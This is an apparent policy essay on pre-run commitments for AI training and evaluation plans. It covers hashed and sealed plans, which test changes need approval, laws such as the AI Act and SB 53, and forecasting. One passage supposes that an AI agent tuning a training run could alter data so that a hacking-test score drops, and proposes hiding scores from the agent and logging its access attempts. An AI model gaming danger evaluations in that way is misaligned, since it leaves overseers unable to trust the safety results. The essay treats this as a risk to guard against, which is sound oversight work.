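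Changes to training and changes to testing need different rules. The planned tests can still measure a model after its training changes, but changing the tests can hide a dangerous ability without making the model any safer.

Adding a test is nearly always harmless. In the earlier example, a test of 200 hacking tasks had a 7% chance of missing a model that was over the threshold. If the developer adds a second, independent test of the same quality, and an alarming score on either one triggers the safeguards, the chance that both miss the model is about 0.5%. If the developer drops the second test after seeing an alarming score on it, the chance of a miss goes back up to 7%.

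The same asymmetry applies to other parts of the plan:

| The developer can do this freely | This needs approval from people who haven't seen the scores |
|---|---|
| Add a test | Drop a test |
| Lower the score that triggers safeguards | Raise it |
| Give the model more attempts or better tools | Give it fewer attempts or worse tools |
| Test an extra checkpoint | Skip a scheduled one |

The effect of adding a test during a run depends on the plan's decision rule. If the plan averages the scores, a developer can offset a bad result by adding a test. For example, if an average above 45% triggers an alarm, a model that scores 50% on the planned test would trigger it, but adding a test on which the model scores 20% lowers the average to 35%. The plan should either let a high score on any single test trigger the alarm or fix the list of tests that enter the average.

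The right to add tests during a run matters because tests are often unfinished when training starts. Hugging Face says it made a mistake by rushing into training SmolLM3 before it had built many of the tests it wanted. A developer in that position can commit to the tests it has and add the others as they become ready.

Sometimes a test is broken and the developer is right to drop it, but the results can be confusing. Marin's model, for example, did very badly on GSM8K with the standard prompts and looked far more reasonable with another style of prompt. A leaked test of dangerous capabilities could likewise make a capable model look weak, and a rule that excludes leaked tasks because they inflate the score would then be wrong about the direction of the error. A developer that drops a test should report the old result next to the new one so that readers can see the effect of the change.

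### When a training change calls for new tests

If the developer changes the training a lot, earlier results on how dangerous the model is may no longer apply. A smooth loss curve doesn't rule this out. Li and Sreedhar trained a model that learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she". By step 925 it got 94% of such cases right, but by step 3,500 it got almost none right, although the data hadn't changed and the drop didn't show in the loss.

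They also removed an ability by editing the training data. When they changed "an" to "a" before vowels in half of the relevant places, the model's accuracy in choosing between the two words fell from 96% to 67%. When they changed all of them, it fell to zero, while several unrelated abilities changed by less than five points. Their models had only 11.5 million parameters, and among larger public models the loss of the "she" rule shrank as model size increased. Still, removing a harmless grammar rule with little effect on those other abilities suggests that a data change could also add or remove a dangerous skill that nobody is monitoring.

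A plan could require a new round of danger tests after any of these:

- a change to the model's design or its optimiser;
- a change that affects more than, say, 5% of the data mix;
- a return to an earlier checkpoint, if training then continues under different settings;
- a set amount of extra training since the last test.

Such a list would have required Marin to test after adding QK-Norm and during each of the final phases, but not after changing its batch size.

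The plan should also say how long to wait after a change before testing the model. Marin's loss took about 10 billion tokens to recover from the change to QK-Norm, or about 300 steps at 33.6 million tokens per step. A test during that recovery would have measured a temporarily damaged model and could have missed an ability that came back a few hours later.

### Too many amendments

A developer can file every change correctly and still end up with a plan that means very little. Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) may have the most amended plan among recent machine-learning preregistrations. Their paper, *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, studies how scoring choices can change which of two models comes out ahead. They froze the plan at 14:59 on 3 October 2026, and the first amendment was logged at 15:01. The log now has 147 amendments, an average of more than two a day.

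Lu and colleagues timestamped each amendment, kept the predictions that failed, and labelled many findings as exploratory. They also disclose that three of their training runs took place in September, before the freeze, and that they chose the margin for treating two scoring methods as equivalent after the freeze. None of this looks like cheating. But few readers will work out how much of the original plan was left, because at ten minutes per amendment it would take three working days.

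A cap on the number of amendments would probably be a bad remedy. Honest developers who reached the cap would have to leave a known fault in place or stop reporting changes. Others would bundle several changes into one amendment, as could be done with the six changes that Sirovatka and colleagues made to Trinity Large. It would be better to count the settings that differ from the original plan and to publish the original and current versions side by side.

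The developer could also have to commit to a new plan when too much has changed, for example when more than a quarter of the settings in the run configuration differ from the original. The new plan would start from the current checkpoint and link to the old plan. The limit on changes should be much tighter for evaluation plans. If the developer loosens a test after seeing any danger score, the result should count as exploratory.

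AI agents will make this problem much bigger. In *LoopTitan*, an agent already launches and stops training runs. If a developer let an agent adjust the learning rate or the data mix once an hour, a 30-day run would have 720 changes. At five minutes each, a person would need 60 hours to review them, and would very likely stop reading carefully long before the end.

The developer can treat the agent as part of the run configuration. The plan would name the model behind the agent, its instructions, the data it receives, and which settings it may change and by how much. Adjustments within those limits would only need to be logged, while changes to the agent or its limits would require an amendment. An auditor may not be able to reproduce the agent's decisions, because language models often give different answers to the same question. But the auditor can still check that each logged adjustment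 was within the limits and repeat parts of the training using those adjustments.

The agent shouldn't see the danger scores either. An agent told to keep a run on schedule might find that a small change to the data lowers the score on a hacking test, and make that change without anyone having intended it. An agent won't hear the scores in casual conversation, as a colleague might, but many agents can search a company's files. The developer therefore has to store the scores where the agent can't access them, and log every attempt to read them.

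## Who asks for pre-run commitments and who makes them

As of December 2026, no government appears to require developers to commit to a training or test plan in a checkable form before a run. Five texts come closest: the EU's AI Act, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

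| Text | What it asks for in advance | Who receives it | What fixes the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 52 | Notice that a model will pass the compute threshold | European Commission | Arrival at the Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | A company-wide safety framework, including when to test during development | The Commission's AI Office | Arrival at the Office |
| SB 53 | A company-wide safety framework | The public | Publication |
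| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | The public and state officials | Publication |
| NIST draft | A written account of what a test should measure | No required recipient | No required timestamp |

### Laws and codes

The European Commission's *Article 52*, an online edition of that part of the AI Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". According to Recital 112 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers can tell before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold, because they allocate computing power up front.

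Suppose a developer reserves enough computing power on 1 March for a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations, starts on 1 April and trains at a steady rate for 90 days. It knew on 1 March that the model would pass the 10²⁵ threshold, so the notice is due by 15 March, before training starts. If the developer claims that it wasn't sure until the run passed the threshold, around 19 April, the notice is due in early May. Outsiders can't easily tell which date is right, because they don't see when the developer reserved the computing power.

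The developer has to show in the notice that the model meets the threshold, but needn't describe the data, the checkpoints or the tests. It may also argue there that the model poses no systemic risk because of "its specific characteristics". Before training, the developer can base that argument only on its plans, so the Commission would have a good reason to ask for a hash of them.

Developers can use the EU Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter write a framework that includes "trigger points" for lighter tests during a model's life. They can define these points by time, training compute or stage of development, so a careful developer could write something close to a checkpoint schedule. They send the framework and any later versions to the AI Office. The framework covers a company's models in general, though.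 Details of how the company tested a particular model go in a separate report, due by the time the model goes on the market. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an appendix to the Code requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. A developer could meet that standard with a test it chose after seeing the results.

SB 53, as signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they set danger thresholds and assess models against them. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments for it. Readers can therefore tell when a developer set its thresholds, but not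 when it chose the test, prompt or checkpoint.

New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the testing. The governor signed the act that December, after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments to bring it close to SB 53. Even the earlier version did not require a test plan in advance.

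### Guidance for evaluators

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the agency's draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The practices are voluntary and meant for technical staff at AI developers, companies that use AI, and outside evaluators. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, evaluators should begin by documenting what they want to measure. PRML's developer writes on Manifund that the draft compares documenting criteria in advance to scientific preregistration.

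The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) praises the draft for covering budgets and stopping conditions in tests of AI agents. It objects that the draft doesn't discuss tests used for certification, which need fixed pass marks and a chain of custody for the evidence. A pre-run commitment could partly meet both needs.

NAAIMES is a network of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, and its guidance of July 2026 builds on the NIST draft. The network tells outside evaluators to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test, and to include this in their report. They may adjust the prompts over several rounds, for instance to reduce refusals, but should record what they changed each time, why, and how it affected the results. From an honest record of this kind, readers could see if a developer had tried five ways of prompting a model and registered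 the weakest. The guidance covers automated tests, mostly of capabilities, and leaves out red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people do something.

### Proposals from researchers

Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors "deep, secure access to non-public information" so they can verify developers' safety and security claims throughout development and deployment. PRML's developer cites their paper as recommending that evaluators preregister their protocols before the results are known. The two ideas work well together because an auditor with such access could read a sealed plan and compare it with the company's logs.

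*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* lists what a company could tell the public or its government before a large run:

- when training will start and end, and how much computation it will use;
- what the data contain, such as biological sequences;
- how capable the company expects the model to be, and whether it will come near a risk threshold;
- how the company will monitor the model during training;
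- where the computing cluster is, who owns it, and how the company protects it;
- who will test the model, with what support, and how many weeks they will have.

Some of these figures can be checked against each other. Training a dense model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a developer that declares 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens should declare about 9 × 10²² operations. If it declared ten times as many, it would need to explain why.

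The proposal also aims to hold companies accountable, since outsiders could later ask whether a company had followed through. Giving the statements to a government would show when they were made, with no need for cryptography. Most of the statements are expectations, though, and a company can fail to meet an expectation without breaking a promise. The paper appeared in January 2025. One of the existing rules it cites, a US executive order that required companies to report on large training runs, was revoked that month.

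### What evaluators do now

Reuel and colleagues included a field for a link to a preregistration in their Evaluation Cards, but none of the 635 benchmarks had one filled in. Some evaluators may still have preregistered, since the cards draw on existing public sources and would not include a plan that was never linked to a benchmark. But the rest of the record suggests that developers disclose little about their tests. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider had reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark. On average, the outsiders had reported 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the developers had reported none.

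PRML's developer could recover a decision rule from only three of 29 case studies from Singapore's programme. According to the OECD, the programme tests applications built on AI models, such as chatbots, and not the underlying models. The count is therefore some evidence of how the assurance industry reports its work, but it reveals little about dangerous-capability tests at the largest developers.

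The clearest example of preregistration by a government tester is in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). Before setting up a model for testing, the institute's staff write, review and approve a plan for the experiments and a draft of the report. The plan covers the tasks, the human or AI scores for comparison, the scoring, the analysis and the kinds of headline claims they expect to make. It also sets guidelines for drawing out the model's abilities, but leaves out the final prompts and settings, which staff can tune only once they have the model.

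The institute says it works this way because companies often want to release a model soon, and a finished plan leaves more of the short testing period for the tests themselves. It doesn't mention filing the plan with an outsider or timestamping it, so a developer unhappy with a result has to take the institute's word that the plan came first. The institute also said it aimed eventually to define in advance which results would count as crossing each threshold, which it had not yet done.

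### Marin's forecasts

Marin, the open project whose 32-billion-parameter run needed many changes, has published two forecasts of how well a model would learn. The first was for the largest model in its Delphi series, which has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. Marin's *About Delphi* says that the preregistered forecast came within 0.2% of the model's final loss.

The team trained smaller models with budgets starting at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. At each budget, it could compare models of different sizes trained with the same amount of computation, find the size with the lowest loss, and extend the trend to larger budgets. Such a trend, called a scaling law, usually has a form like

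L(C) = E + A / C^α,

where L is the loss, C is the amount of computation, and E, A and α are numbers fitted to the smaller runs. The forecast for the run of 10²³ operations used 300 times less computation than the run itself.

The second forecast was for a mixture-of-experts model that uses 16 billion of its 129 billion parameters at a time. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, gives the registered loss as 2.252, for a run that used about as much computation as Delphi's largest. According to the site that republished the post in May, the actual loss was lower than forecast. That is good news about the model, but in a test of forecasting skill, a miss of 0.01 counts the same in either direction. A forecaster can make a run look good by predicting a slightly higher loss than they expect.

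Neither forecast is a safety commitment, because Marin only said what it expected to happen. It didn't promise to run a particular danger test or to stop if the loss came out differently. Loss also averages over all the text the model predicts, so a large gain in a narrow skill such as finding software flaws may hardly change it. Loss is also easier to report honestly, because a team that wants a low loss has no reason to hide one, whereas a developer may badly want a danger test to come out low.

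The method could still be useful for safety. Marin also forecasts scores on ordinary tests of knowledge, code and mathematics by predicting loss from computation and then scores from loss. A developer could do the same for a hacking test and include the expected score in its evaluation plan, to compare with the result. This only works if the smaller models can solve some of the tasks, because scores of zero give no trend to extrapolate.

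### An announcement compared with a sealed plan

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Thousands of people could read and copy the statement, so it needs no hash or timestamp to prove what Anthropic said, and anyone can object if the company does something else.

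But they would have trouble finding out if it did, because outsiders don't see when a run starts. The company also continues smaller-scale research in the meantime, so somebody would have to say where research ends and pretraining begins. A sealed plan, by contrast, could specify every setting of the run, but until the company opened it, the public would learn only that a file existed.

The two would work better together. Anthropic could say now that it will derive the run's random seed from a specific value that a public service will first release in January. If an auditor later confirmed the seed, that would prove that this run had not begun in December.

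### Who should see the plan

Some parts of a plan could be made public, while others would do harm if they leaked. A developer can use a Merkle root to commit to the whole plan at once and then show different parts to different readers.

| Part of the plan | Who could read it before the run | Risk of showing it more widely |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rule and number of attempts | Everybody | Small |
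| Dates and amount of computation | Regulator | Competitors learn when to expect a new model |
| Architecture and data | Auditor, on the developer's premises | Loss of trade secrets |
| Test tasks | Outside tester | Someone trains a model on them, or learns from them how to cause harm |

*What information should be shared* acknowledges that dates and computation can be commercially sensitive, and proposes weighing this against the benefit to society of sharing them. Some of this information won't stay secret anyway. The paper argues that a gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for training the largest models, and satellite images often show the power plant next to it.

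If a developer posts a hash only when it is about to train a model, the hash reveals the timing of the run even though it hides the plan. The developer could instead post a hash on the first day of every month, using a salted blank file when it has no plan, and reveal the contents of all twelve files on a fixed date a year later. Until then, competitors could not tell from the hashes when it planned to train.

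The test tasks are the only part the developer shouldn't see. NAAIMES recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce the risk that a model has trained on them. The AI Security Institute wants companies to guarantee that they won't log its tests, and would rather not reveal its full methods to them. The tester can therefore seal the tasks and publish their hash before it gets the model. This also protects the developer, because a tester seeking an alarming headline could otherwise drop the tasks the model had failed.

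Developers could also use hashes under SB 53, which lets them redact trade secrets from the documents they publish but requires them to keep the full text for five years. Computing a salted hash of the full text takes seconds, and publishing it with the redacted version would let an investigator later confirm that the company had kept the same document.

A developer can make its commitment to the public, an auditor or a regulator, but none of them is enough alone. The public can't check a sealed plan. An auditor can, but as Brundage and colleagues found, developers heavily influence the terms on which assessors work. A regulator can punish a false statement, but it may not have staff with time to read hundreds of pages of settings. The best arrangement is probably to publish the hash and the decision rule, let an auditor read the rest, and give the regulator the power to make the developer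 unseal the plan.

### Cost and developers' objections

Hashes and timestamps cost almost nothing, so nearly all the expense is staff time. If three people spend four weeks writing and reviewing a plan at $150 an hour, it costs $72,000. That is 0.07% of a $100 million training run but 7% of a $1 million one, which is a good argument for exempting small developers, as the compute thresholds in EU and California rules already do. *What information should be shared* adds that companies planning a large run already have most of the information. The AI Security Institute's experience suggests that a commitment just moves some of the work earlier, to a time when staff are under less pressure.

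Someone also has to build and maintain the tools. PRML's developer put the cost of linking its commitments to evidence from the actual test at $13,000 and the cost of an independent security review at $5,000. These sums are small, but they cover only one simple file format for pass marks, and checking a large training run would cost much more.

PRML's developer says the best objection so far came from an assurance firm, which said that its assessment plan already fixes the criteria before testing. An outside timestamp adds little for a client who trusts the firm. It matters more to people who weren't involved in the assessment, such as a regulator reading the report two years later. Hashing an existing plan takes little effort, but a firm won't do it unless someone who reads its reports asks.

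The developer of PRML has set a deadline to test demand for the format. The project will go into maintenance mode unless, by 1 February 2027, someone who relies on evaluations requires a PRML receipt, a customer pays for work that uses the format, or another evaluation tool adopts it as an option. The original deadline was 1 December 2026, and only adoption by another tool would have met it. In August the developer moved the date and added the other two ways to pass, citing the timing of funding decisions, and posted a correction explaining the change. An auditor should examine this change closely because it made the test easier to pass, but the developer did disclose it.

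A company's lawyers may have a more serious worry, that anyone suing the company could use a dated plan as evidence of where the company departed from it. SB 53 already forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A detailed plan would make such a statement easier to disprove. Plans are partly meant to do this, but a careful company could then face more legal trouble than a rival that wrote nothing down. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by protecting developers that promptly disclose honest changes.

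When commitments are voluntary, a developer that publishes a decision rule may have to delay a product if a test score is too high, while a competitor with no rule can call the same score inconclusive. Companies will therefore be reluctant to go first. The EU could change this with few new procedures, since developers of the largest models already have to notify the Commission, often before training ends. The Commission could ask each of them to include a hash of its training and test plans in the notice, and to send a new hash whenever the plans change.
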